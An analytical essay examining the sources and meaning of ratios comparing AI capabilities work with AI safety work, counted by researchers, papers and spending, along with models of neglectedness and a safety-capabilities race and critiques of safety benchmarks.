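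This reflects a disagreement about how AI will develop. Some researchers expect that lessons from today's models will carry over to slightly stronger ones, which can then help align their successors. They would count several hundred people as working on the problem. Others think that methods that depend on a model being weaker than its supervisors will fail when it matters most, so they would consider the short list about right. Aschenbrenner was close to this second view in 2023. No headcount can settle the disagreement, because the two camps would classify the same person's job differently.

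If the safety count includes only people working directly on aligning superintelligence, the capabilities count should include only people working directly on building it. Those people are mostly at a few companies, and there are far fewer than 100,000 of them.

### Counting papers instead of people

Publication counts offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's list of organizations. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that "an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". The paper is the *Science* version of their 2023 paper and repeats its one-third call. If all other AI papers count as capabilities research, the ratio is between about 32:1 and 99:1. The two ends almost match Harris's 30:1 and Hinton's 99:1, though both men spoke a year earlier and were referring to people.

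Bengio and colleagues cited two sources from Georgetown University: a report from its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and ETO's online data on safety research, which relied on CSET staff to define the field. Ashwin Acharya coauthored both the CSET report and the *Science* paper. The two sources are therefore less independent than they might appear, though they measured safety in different ways.

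The CSET report is Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning covers methods by which a system learns what people want it to do, so that nobody has to write the goal down exactly. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups research papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another, and narrowed it down in four steps:

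1. They chose keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning".
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
4. They checked a random sample from each of the 13 and kept the eight in which at least 40% of the papers were relevant.

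Those eight clusters held 15,197 papers, or 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the clusters that were mostly about AI. Toner and Acharya reported this share as "less than 1 percent". It implies a ratio of about 124:1, which is outside the range in *Science*.

The 0.8% could be too high or too low. The researchers estimated that some 12,500 of the 15,197 papers were really about safety, which would give a ratio of about 150:1. But they also expected many safety papers to be in clusters they had excluded.

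Few of the papers Toner and Acharya counted have much to do with loss of control. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples. These are inputs altered to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers that a car's software reads as a speed limit. Much of the reward-learning work aims to make robots more responsive to their users. Toner and Acharya did find one cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of advanced AI, which includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but they left it out of the total because most of it isn't technical. They judged 41% of its papers, about 520, relevant to safety. Counting only those would put the ratio above 3,600:1.

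ETO, by contrast, used a classifier to sort articles one at a time. CSET staff first labeled a sample of articles as safety research or not. The team then wrote rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. They used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained the classifier on those labels. ETO defined safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes explaining a model's decisions, removing bias, testing systems in use and getting them to coordinate with people. It leaves out most work on privacy and purely philosophical arguments about fairness.

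With that definition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. Semafor reported a higher share, 5%, for papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, which would make the American ratio 19:1. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. The number of safety articles per year roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research as a whole grew too, and the share was still about 2%.

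Neither Georgetown source explains the 3% at the top of the range in *Science*. It may allow for error around ETO's 2%, and the bottom of the range may be the CSET figure rounded up. The range also combines different definitions of safety, so its width does not measure the uncertainty in the estimate for any one definition.

ETO's current data, for 2019 to 2024, imply that safety makes up about 2.8% of AI research articles, or a ratio of about 35:1. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the safety total, which makes about 56,000 worldwide. The nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine are roughly 10% of all AI research, so there are about 2 million AI articles overall. The apparent rise from 2% may be partly due to rounding, since "about 2%" could mean anything up to 2.5%. ETO also changed how it sorts articles into fields between the two releases.

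The change has been much faster at the top machine-learning conferences. In the same language-model count, safety rose from 1% of accepted papers in 2022 (48 of 4,998) to 8.3% in 2026. If every other paper counts as capabilities research, the ratio fell from 103:1 to 11:1 in four years. ETO's wider pool includes thousands of applied papers from medicine, engineering and other fields, where few authors have any reason to write about AI safety.

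## Where did the spending ratios come from, and do they add up?

Spending ratios are usually far more lopsided than ratios of people or papers. Harris, who put the headcount ratio at 30:1 in 2023, put the spending ratio at 1,000:1 in 2025 and at 2,000:1 in 2026. A machine-compiled wiki goes as high as 10,000:1 and names the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the source of that figure. Searches found no calculation by either man behind these figures. A rough calculation with figures from 2025 and 2026 reaches 1,000:1 only if all US capital expenditure on AI counts as capabilities spending.

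### Early comparisons of money

A spending ratio appeared in February 2017, five years before Todd's headcount ratio. In the forum thread *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, a commenter wrote, without citing a source, that AI research got "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research. The commenter thought it would be weird for a project to spend only 1% of its effort on making sure it was doing the right thing.

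The two sides of that ratio are fairly comparable, since both are research funding. The thread also includes a comparison with civil engineering, where people speak simply of building bridges and assume the bridges should stay up. If AI developers treated safety the same way, they would have no separate safety budget to count.

Around 2022, 80,000 Hours made a looser comparison between the tens of millions of dollars a year spent on reducing the worst risks from AI and the billions spent on making AI more powerful. The figures show that capabilities spending was larger, but they are too broad to support a particular ratio. If safety gets $100 million and capabilities $1 billion, the ratio is 10:1, but if safety gets $10 million and capabilities $10 billion, it is 1,000:1.

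### From Russell to Harris

Harris gave the 1,000:1 figure, without naming a source, in an interview at DLD Munich 2025, a technology conference. DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI* quotes him on "a thousand-to-one gap" between the money for making AI more powerful and the money for "making AI safe or defending society". Defending society covers much more than safety research. Harris wanted investors to fund "societal adaptation and resilience", and he worried that AI would disrupt millions of jobs before people had another way to earn a living, so a retraining program for office workers might count as safety spending. It is hard to believe that the world spent so little on a category that broad.

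In April 2026 Harris gave the higher ratio on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, saying there is "currently a 2,000-to-1 gap estimated by Stuart Russell", according to The Singju Post's transcript. This time he counted safety spending as money for making AI "controllable, aligned, or safe", and didn't mention defending society. The ratio had doubled in little more than a year, which could reflect growth in AI investment, the narrower definition of safety spending, or a different source. Harris then asked what happens when you "accelerate your car by 2,000x" without steering, which treats a ratio of budgets as a ratio of speeds.

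Russell, a professor at Berkeley and coauthor of a standard AI textbook, has spent more than a decade studying how people could keep control of AI systems. Searches found no talk, paper or interview in which he gives the 2,000:1 ratio himself. Russell (2023) had earlier told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, that the potential benefits of AGI were "already creating massive investment flows", but the testimony's executive summary contains no ratio.

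One possible calculation uses a figure from another interview. According to *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), a machine-written summary of a podcast with Russell, he put investment in AGI at about $500 billion in 2024. Dividing that by 2,000 gives $250 million for safety, a plausible total for a year of grants and public money. But there is no evidence that Russell did this division, and a machine-written summary is a weak source even for the $500 billion.

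The two spending figures in a ratio also need to cover the same period. Harris said in the 2026 interview that "trillions of dollars" were going into AI, and a sum of that size almost certainly covers several years. Dividing it by a single year of safety spending would give a ratio several times too high. Harris did not say whether Russell's estimate covered one year or more.

Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), a summary of the *Modern Wisdom* episode, reports that Russell "estimates a staggering 2,000-to-1 funding gap" but doesn't mention that the number came from Harris. Anyone quoting Russell from this summary would be relying on a third-hand report, probably without realizing it.

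### What counts on each side

A spending ratio depends mostly on whose safety spending is included and which AI spending counts as capabilities. Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online collection of AI data and charts, puts the ratio anywhere from 200:1 to 1,200:1, depending on whether the big technology companies' capital expenditure counts as AI spending and whether their own safety teams count as safety spending.

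On the safety side, philanthropic grants are the easiest money to count. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a guide for people looking for funding, uses grant data to improve earlier estimates. Grant data works well for nonprofits funded by donations, but it misses safety teams on company payrolls and government institutes that test AI models with public money.

Leaving out company teams can make the ratio move in the wrong direction. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reports that several key researchers left MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies paid much more, so safety spending rose significantly, though the effect on research output may have been smaller.

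Suppose a researcher earns $100,000 at a nonprofit and moves to a company that pays $500,000 for the same work. Measured safety spending falls by $100,000 if only grants are counted, but rises by $400,000 if company spending is included. The ratio therefore gets worse under the first method and better under the second, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

Research spending is the closest measure of capabilities research. It covers the salaries of people who develop new models and the chips they use for experiments and training. This spending is hard to separate from ordinary product development, so people often use private investment or capital expenditure instead.

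Private investment, the money that investors put into AI companies, is a loose measure of spending on capabilities research. Much of it goes to firms that use other companies' models to build products, such as software that writes up doctors' notes. Firms may also spend the money they raise in one year over several years.

Capital expenditure is even larger. A company that expects its chips to last five years would normally record only a fifth of their cost as an expense each year. Companies also use the same chips to answer customers' questions and do safety research.

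Adding private investment to capital expenditure can count the same dollar twice. If investors give an AI developer $10 billion, and the developer pays $8 billion of it to a cloud company that spends the money on a data center, adding the two figures gives $18 billion, even though investors put in only $10 billion.

### A calculation for 2026

The best-sourced figure for 2026 is for capabilities spending. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that analysts expected US capital expenditure on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. Searches found no equally solid total for safety grants or government institutes in 2025 or 2026, so any estimate of safety spending has to start from headcounts.

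One estimate starts with McAleese's 2025 count of about 1,100 people, who would cost $220 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. Olson counted 373 safety staff at four AI companies, who would add $373 million at an assumed $1 million each, for a total of $593 million. The two counts overlap slightly because McAleese included some company staff.

Two smaller capabilities totals give an idea of the ratio without the whole data-center boom. The first is payroll. Olson's four companies had about 10,600 employees outside safety, who would cost $10.6 billion at the same $1 million each. This is an imperfect measure of capabilities spending because it includes salespeople and lawyers and leaves out chips.

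The second is an estimate of what companies spend on computing power for training. Globaia reports that running a model for its users takes 3 to 10 times as much computing power over the model's lifetime as training it. Training would then take 9% to 25% of the total. If capital expenditure divides the same way, $55 billion to $150 billion of the $600 billion is for training.

| Capabilities spending | McAleese's 1,100 people ($220 million) | With company safety staff added ($593 million) |
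|---|---|---|
| Other staff at four AI companies, $10.6 billion | 48:1 | 18:1 |
| Training, low estimate, $55 billion | 250:1 | 93:1 |
| Training, high estimate, $150 billion | 682:1 | 253:1 |
| All US capital expenditure on AI, $600 billion | 2,727:1 | 1,012:1 |

Only the bottom row reaches 1,000:1. Harris's 1,000:1 is close to that row's figure that counts company safety staff, and the 2,000:1 he credited to Russell falls between the row's two figures. Both ratios are therefore possible, but only if every data center counts as a capabilities project.

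The 1,012:1 ratio is also sensitive to its assumptions. It drops to 738:1 if McAleese's 1,100 people cost $400,000 each instead of $200,000, or to 757:1 if the headcounts miss $200 million of government spending. The 2,727:1 ratio is less sensitive, staying above 1,000:1 even at $400,000 each, but it leaves out most of the people who do safety work inside the companies.

Other errors make the bottom row too low. The $600 billion leaves out data centers outside the United States, while McAleese counted safety organizations worldwide. Analysts also expected spending to exceed $600 billion.

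Working backwards from the ratios tests them without a guess about salaries. If capabilities spending is $600 billion, a ratio of 1,000:1 implies $600 million for safety, 2,000:1 implies $300 million and 10,000:1 implies $60 million. Divided among McAleese's 1,100 people, that is about $545,000, $273,000 or $55,000 each. The first two amounts are plausible for researchers and their overheads. The third would barely pay a junior researcher, even before the cost of offices and computing power.

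A single organization's fundraising also makes 10,000:1 hard to believe. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Donors may spread those payments over several years, but the commitments to this one nonprofit equal half of the $60 million that 10,000:1 would allow for the whole field in a year. The ratio could be right only if it counted a small part of safety spending, which appears to be how the wiki reached it.

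### One wiki, several ratios

The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, last updated in December 2025, attributes the 10,000:1 ratio to Russell. Just below, it compares more than $100 billion that companies spend on building AGI with about $10 million of "public sector safety research". Those two numbers do give 10,000:1, but the comparison counts private spending on capabilities and only public spending on safety, so it leaves out all the safety research that companies and charities pay for.

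The $10 million is too low even as a count of public money, because it matches the page's entry for the US AI Safety Institute alone. Adding the page's entries for Britain ($100 million) and Canada ($50 million) brings the total to $160 million and lowers the ratio to 625:1. These entries have a starting year but no end date, so some may cover several years, which would raise the ratio again.

The same page estimates total safety funding at $250 million to $400 million a year. Against $100 billion, that gives a ratio of 250:1 to 400:1, so 10,000:1 is at least 25 times too high by this estimate. With the page's figure of $131.5 billion for venture capital in AI startups in 2024, the ratio is 329:1 to 526:1.

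The summary at the top of the page nevertheless describes safety research as a whole as under-resourced, "with spending ratios estimated at 1:10,000 or worse". It drops the words "public sector", adds "or worse", and reverses the ratio by putting safety first. Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that the safety figure originally covered only one kind of funding.

The total of $250 million to $400 million isn't reliable either. The entries with amounts add up to between $175 million and $180 million, and nothing on the page accounts for the rest. The two charitable funders on the list together give $15 million to $20 million a year, less than the commitments FAR.AI secured in 2025. One of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is among FAR.AI's main supporters.

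A companion page on the same site, EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, gives a ratio of roughly 100:1 to 150:1. But it puts capabilities spending at more than $100 billion a year and estimates safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion, which gives 80:1 to 143:1. Elsewhere the page gives a current safety total of about $500 million, which would make the ratio 200:1.

The wiki therefore gives a ratio of 10,000:1 on one page and as little as 100:1 on another, both based on the same $100 billion, so campaigners and companies could each cite it for a number that suits them. Most of the increase in the safety total comes from $400 million to $700 million for AI companies' internal teams, which the first page lists as "undisclosed".

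### What AI companies don't disclose

Searches found no frontier developer that publishes a budget dividing its spending between safety and capabilities. EA Crux Project based its figures, including the estimate of $400 million to $700 million for internal teams, on published safety team sizes, other public reporting and grant databases, not on company accounts. It also says that Anthropic already allocates 5% to 8% to safety, without naming a source or saying whether this is a share of staff, money or computing power.

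Outsiders can count the people on a safety team, as Olson did, and guess at their pay. That estimate leaves out computing power, which could easily cost more than the salaries. Some companies have pledged computing power to safety, but a pledge doesn't show how much they spent.

This gap has a large effect on the calculation for 2026, which includes no computing power for safety. If the companies devoted 1% of the $150 billion for training to safety research, that would add $1.5 billion to the safety side, more than twice the $593 million for everyone's salaries, and the ratio would fall from 253:1 to 71:1. At 5%, it would be 18:1. The same 1% would lower the ratio in the bottom row from 1,012:1 to 286:1.

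Nobody outside the companies can say which of these percentages is closest to the truth. Critics who leave out internal spending are treating it as zero, which is certainly wrong for any company with a safety team. When a company says it invests heavily in safety but gives no amount, outsiders can't check the claim. Any precise spending ratio for the whole field therefore depends on a guess about the companies' internal spending, even if the person quoting it doesn't know that.

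A company could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing each year what it pays its safety staff and what share of its research computing power they use. Some uncertainty would remain, because the company would still have to decide how to classify work like InstructGPT.

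## What does a lopsided ratio prove?

People have cited capabilities-to-safety ratios to support at least five conclusions: that one more safety researcher does an unusual amount of good, that one more capabilities researcher does little harm, that the safety problem may be solvable because hardly anyone has tried to solve it, that AI companies are reckless, and that budgets should shift toward safety. Even an accurate ratio doesn't establish any of these without further premises.

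### Hope, alarm and recruitment

Todd and Hinton both used the imbalance to recruit. Todd wanted newcomers to know that the safety field wasn't full, and Hinton was advising young researchers on where they could have the most impact.

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner also argued that the lack of progress so far was "~zero evidence" against alignment being solvable, because the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4, let alone AGI. He treated the 100,000 machine-learning researchers in his ratio as a sign of alignment's neglect, but he also found their number encouraging because alignment could recruit from them.

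One reader replied that 100,000 against 300 was "why I still have hope", because "Humanity has not tried to solve alignment yet." The reader urged people to publish their ideas and apply for funding. The reader had some sympathy with some people in the field who worry that a new alignment researcher may accidentally speed up AI, but thought that one more person among 100,000 was "a drop in the bucket".

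Another commenter used the same 100,000 figure to argue for stopping AI development. They suspected that alignment was impossible even in principle, because people, companies and countries are not aligned with one another, and feared that the promise of a solution encouraged the industry to go faster. They wanted the world's 8 billion people to restrain the "100,000 or so AI researchers, devs, and entrepreneurs" who were putting them in danger. The resulting ratio of 80,000:1 makes the capabilities side look tiny.

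Aschenbrenner was right that a small field's failure to solve alignment proves little, but the field's small size is no reason to think alignment is more likely to be solvable either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable, and that even if it is, 300 people would have had a 95% chance of failing by now. Their failure should lower the 50% only to 49%. If 100,000 people had tried, with only a 20% chance of failing if the problem was solvable, their failure should lower it to 17%. Someone who started at 5% should stay close to 5% after the small field's failure.

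A ratio can't show that companies are reckless unless it is clear why they employ so few safety researchers. Harris gave his 30:1 ratio in a talk about companies racing to release AI, and the audience could easily hear it as an accusation. Aschenbrenner explicitly rejected that reading of his figure for OpenAI, writing that the company "would love to hire more alignment researchers" but that few great researchers were working on the problem. By contrast, a reader who had applied to DeepMind's scalable alignment team described a small, fixed number of places. Companies choose to cap places, but they are at most partly to blame for a shortage of applicants. Another reader suggested asking each company how many people it had working on alignment and publishing the answers. That would put pressure on companies in either case, since a company short of applicants can still raise pay or train people.

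Bengio and colleagues made the case for shifting budgets when they called for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A ratio can't settle that case either, because the current split doesn't show what the right one would be.

### The value of one more safety researcher

Todd's argument depends on neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives. He uses it as a sign of how much one more person or dollar would achieve. 80,000 Hours compares problems by multiplying how large, how solvable and how neglected each one is.

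A simple formula shows how neglectedness affects the value of additional work. Suppose the total benefit of safety work is *a* · ln(*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety work, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* is larger for problems that are more important or easier to solve. The benefit grows with *S*, but more and more slowly. One more unit of work adds about *a*/*S*, the slope of the curve. With 300 researchers, a newcomer adds about *a*/300, and with 600, half as much.

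This formula does not include *C*, the number of capabilities researchers. If Harris's 30:1 compared 300 safety researchers with 9,000 others, and Aschenbrenner's 300:1 compared 300 with 100,000, a newcomer to safety is worth *a*/300 in both cases, despite the tenfold gap between the ratios. But if two fields have the same *a* and the same 300:1 ratio, and one has 30 safety researchers while the other has 300, a newcomer to safety does ten times as much good in the smaller field.

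Someone deciding whether to join the safety field therefore needs to know *S*, which is uncertain and can't be worked out from a ratio alone. 80,000 Hours gave an interval of 100 to 1,500 people for 2022, which makes the value of a newcomer uncertain by a factor of 15. McAleese counted 300 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, which implies that this value halved in three years, even if capabilities research grew faster.

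Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, gave theoretical reasons to expect roughly logarithmic returns. One applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose alignment could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to bring success. The range contains about 13.3 doublings, so each adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 30,000 to 60,000 researcher-years adds the same amount as going from 300 to 600, but takes a hundred times as much work. In this version, *S* is all the work done so far, which a single year's headcount doesn't measure.

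Oesterheld (2020) argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the curves of returns for different problems can differ in both scale and shape, so the resources already invested in a problem don't determine how much the next dollar will achieve. In early 2020, for example, almost nobody had spent anything on a Covid vaccine, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved very little, because making and distributing a vaccine for billions of people costs far more. If alignment is similar, one person joining a tiny field achieves almost nothing unless many others follow.

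A field may also be small for a good reason. If funders all know the facts, share the same values and move their money to wherever it does the most good, *a*/*S* is the same for every problem. A problem with a tenth of the importance then has a tenth of the researchers, and a newcomer does no more good there than anywhere else. For this reason, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* calls neglectedness a "weak proxy" where other funders are well informed and fairly rational and have similar values. *Against neglectedness* argues that the charity 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight.

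AI safety advocates do have a reason to think companies underinvest in safety. A company pays the full cost of its safety research but may bear only part of the cost of an accident. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) how steamboat, mining and aviation companies once neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. That history supports the neglectedness argument better than any ratio does, because it explains why the market would leave useful safety work undone.

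### A race between safety and capabilities

*C* does matter if safety researchers have to finish before capabilities researchers build something dangerous. In a simple model of such a race, the chance of solving the safety problem in any given year is proportional to *S*, and the chance that dangerous AI arrives is proportional to *C*. The probability that safety comes first is then

P = *S* ÷ (*S* + *kC*)

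where *k* compares the effect of an average capabilities researcher with that of an average safety researcher. If *k* is 1, one capabilities researcher brings dangerous AI closer as fast as one safety researcher brings a solution closer. If *k* is 0.01, it takes 100 capabilities researchers to do that.

The table starts from Aschenbrenner's numbers, 300 and 100,000.

| *k* | Chance that safety comes first | With 600 safety researchers | With 200,000 capabilities researchers | Gain from one more safety researcher (percentage points) |
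|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 37.5% | 13% | 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 75% | 86% | 60% | 0.062 |

A ratio of 333:1 is compatible with almost certain failure and with probable success, depending on *k*, and nobody has measured *k*.

In this model, one more safety researcher raises *P* by about *kC* ÷ (*S* + *kC*)², and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about *kS* ÷ (*S* + *kC*)². Dividing the first by the second gives *C*/*S*, the capabilities-to-safety ratio, so one safety researcher offsets 333 average capabilities researchers. This supports the "drop in the bucket" argument. Halving the number of capabilities researchers would also raise *P* exactly as much as doubling the number of safety researchers, so the model supports slowing AI development as much as it supports recruitment.

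A more lopsided race can be a weaker reason to join the safety side. For a field of 300, a newcomer adds the most when the two sides are evenly matched and P is 50%. When *k* is 1, the race is nearly lost, and a newcomer adds about a sixtieth of what they would add when *k* is 0.01. Some people think the real race is nearly lost. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a reply to his 2024 essay on the path to superhuman AI, argues that technical alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in the time available. Its writer still wants some people to do this research, but thinks plans should not depend on its success.

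The model simplifies a lot by treating safety as a single problem that researchers either solve or don't, and by assuming that their chance of success doesn't improve as they learn. It also assumes that building dangerous AI before solving the problem leads to disaster, which some critics dispute.

### Who brings dangerous AI closer?

Most of the 100,000 people in Aschenbrenner's ratio do not work on anything close to the most capable models, so critics can fairly object that most of them are not racing against anyone. Suppose the only people who bring dangerous AI closer are the roughly 1,500 staff that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had in early 2023. *C* then falls to 1,500, but each of those people has about 67 times the average effect of the original 100,000. The product *kC* stays the same, and so does the chance that safety comes first. Advocates can therefore accept the objection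 and still believe that safety is losing the race.

But they can't keep the "drop in the bucket" argument, because with 1,500 people on the other side, one safety researcher offsets only five of them. By this calculation, someone who trains image models for a hospital does almost no harm, while someone who joins a frontier developer to build its next system cancels a fifth of a safety researcher's work. Some people far from the frontier also contribute to it indirectly, by inventing methods that the big companies adopt or by teaching their future employees, so the number of people one safety researcher offsets is probably somewhere between 5 and 333.

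### Safety work that advances capabilities

Safety researchers can also speed up capabilities work, as OpenAI's Alignment team did with InstructGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor write that alignment has been "instrumental" in the commercial deployment of language models.

In the race model, if a safety researcher also does as much for capabilities as *q* average capabilities researchers, the net effect is good as long as *q* is less than *C*/*S*. With Aschenbrenner's figures, the researcher would have to do the work of more than 333 average capabilities researchers to cause net harm. Counting only frontier staff lowers the limit to five, and the inventors of a method as useful as training on human feedback could easily exceed that. The best defense of such work is that it may do far more for safety than an average safety researcher's work, which would raise the limit. Capabilities researchers might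 also have soon found the same method themselves.

Ren and colleagues make a similar complaint about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Researchers often test oversight methods on two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and QuALITY. Scores on these correlated with general capability at 77.7% and 88.8%, respectively, and Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods were repackaged ways of making models more capable. The correlations don't establish that, because they compare different models, while an oversight experiment can hold the model fixed and test whether a new method helps a weaker judge reach the right answer more often.

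Other safety work seems less closely tied to capabilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks), found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than using larger models alone would be expected to. A safety researcher worried about advancing capabilities could choose work of that kind.

### Too few people, or too few ideas?

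More researchers may not help much if the field lacks good ideas. In one forum debate, an alignment researcher argued that $100 billion a year in government money would attract many people whose projects had little to do with the real problem. These newcomers would soon make up more than 90% of the field, set its standards and decide who got grants. The researcher thought that cancer research had suffered from something similar, but that clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and that alignment has no equally good test.

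Opponents replied that even a very wasteful field of cancer research achieves more than 300 perfectly coordinated people could. One pointed to pure mathematics in France, where the state pays for unusually many permanent jobs and mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States. Another participant thought this was a poor comparison because mathematicians can check a proof, while the mathematics in an alignment paper may be correct and still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

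The neglectedness formula can account for this dispute if *S* counts only useful work. If 270 of 300 researchers are doing work that won't help, *S* is 30. A newcomer with a good idea is then worth ten times as much as if *S* were 300, but one who joins the 270 is worth nothing. The ratio is the same in both cases, so someone would have to judge the research itself, as Aschenbrenner did.

Access to models may be an even tighter limit. One reader told Aschenbrenner that people who can't train models close to the cutting edge have to work on toy models, theory or something else entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting AI to a few companies because only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. If access is the main constraint, another 300 researchers at universities would improve the headcount ratio but do little for safety. The share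 of computing power that goes to safety would then be a better measure.

### What if safety is cheaper?

A lopsided spending ratio proves neglect only if safety research needs more money than it gets. If building advanced AI cost $1 trillion and all the useful research on making it safe cost $1 billion, a ratio of 1,000:1 would fully fund the safety research.

Some safety problems may need no extra work because better models solve them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 81.2% between safety scores and general capability. They advised researchers to leave such problems alone and focus on those that larger models won't fix. Some of those problems get worse as models improve. More capable models were more inclined to repeat whatever answer the user preferred (safety scores had a correlation of −66.8% with capability),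 and they knew more that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks (−81% to −88%, depending on the field).

Safety may also require more work than capabilities. One of Aschenbrenner's readers argued that a capabilities researcher succeeds by finding one way to improve a system, while an alignment researcher has to rule out every way it might go badly wrong. The reader added that experiments on today's models can't show whether a method will work on a future design.

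Aschenbrenner wanted "billion-dollar, large-scale efforts" comparable to the moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid vaccines. Analysts expected US capital expenditure on AI to reach $600 billion or more in 2026. If someone spent $1 billion on such an effort that year, the ratio would still be about 600:1, so funding the kind of project he asked for could leave campaigners with a ratio that sounds just as bad.

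### Targets and relabelling

If a company promises a fixed share for safety, the easiest way to keep the promise is to count more of its existing work as safety. The hypothetical lab with 100 researchers could raise its safety share from 5% to 25% by reclassifying the 20 people who train models on human feedback, without changing anyone's job.

Ren and colleagues described three ways this was already happening in 2024. People assumed that research by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher must be safety research. Companies reported gains in capability as gains in safety to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators were watching. And researchers described ordinary work as safety work to win grants. They also found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined rose along with general capability, which could make this easier.

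The choice of measure can be enough to make a gain in capabilities look like progress on safety. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration across language models. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. A company could train a more accurate model, report a better Brier score and call it progress on safety, even if the model's confidence matched its accuracy no better than before.

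This happens even when a test's designers warn against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions where the text makes the right answer clear. Its designers meant these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias, and scores on the clear questions mostly track capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a safety result.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found more weaknesses in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for risks that their designers had specified in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, in which a rude answer and a dangerous one count the same. The paper also warned of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and the related Campbell's law.

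*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would catch all of them, and about 52.7% of its verdicts would be correct. Its F1 would be 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

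These results also make it harder to enforce Ren and colleagues' rule that safety progress must be separable from capability. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that models recognized. The second correlation had been 0.85 with just the first nine models. A company could choose the measure, or the set of models, that made its work count as safety progress under the rule.

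Supporters of a target share can reply that companies could game any target, including a safety score. A budget share leaves records that an outside auditor can check, if someone other than the company decides in advance what counts as safety. The relabelling objection is therefore much stronger against a voluntary pledge than against an audited rule, though an auditor would still need a policy on how to classify training with human feedback.

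### Critics who reject the framing

Some critics think advocates are worried about the wrong danger. In April 2023 the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked Harris and Raskin's talk in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. The article doesn't mention the 30:1 ratio. It concentrates on the talk's claim that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents answered the question about losing control of AI, and 81 of them, or half, put the chance at 10% or higher. The proportion was right, but the talk made the sample sound more than four times as large as it was.

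Weiss-Blatt thought talk of extinction distracted from real problems such as deepfakes, bias and weak cybersecurity. In the neglectedness formula, that amounts to saying *a* is close to zero for safety research in the narrow sense, in which case a tiny field is the right size. Work on the problems Weiss-Blatt listed is safety research in the broad sense, so someone could agree with the article and still find a broad ratio worrying.

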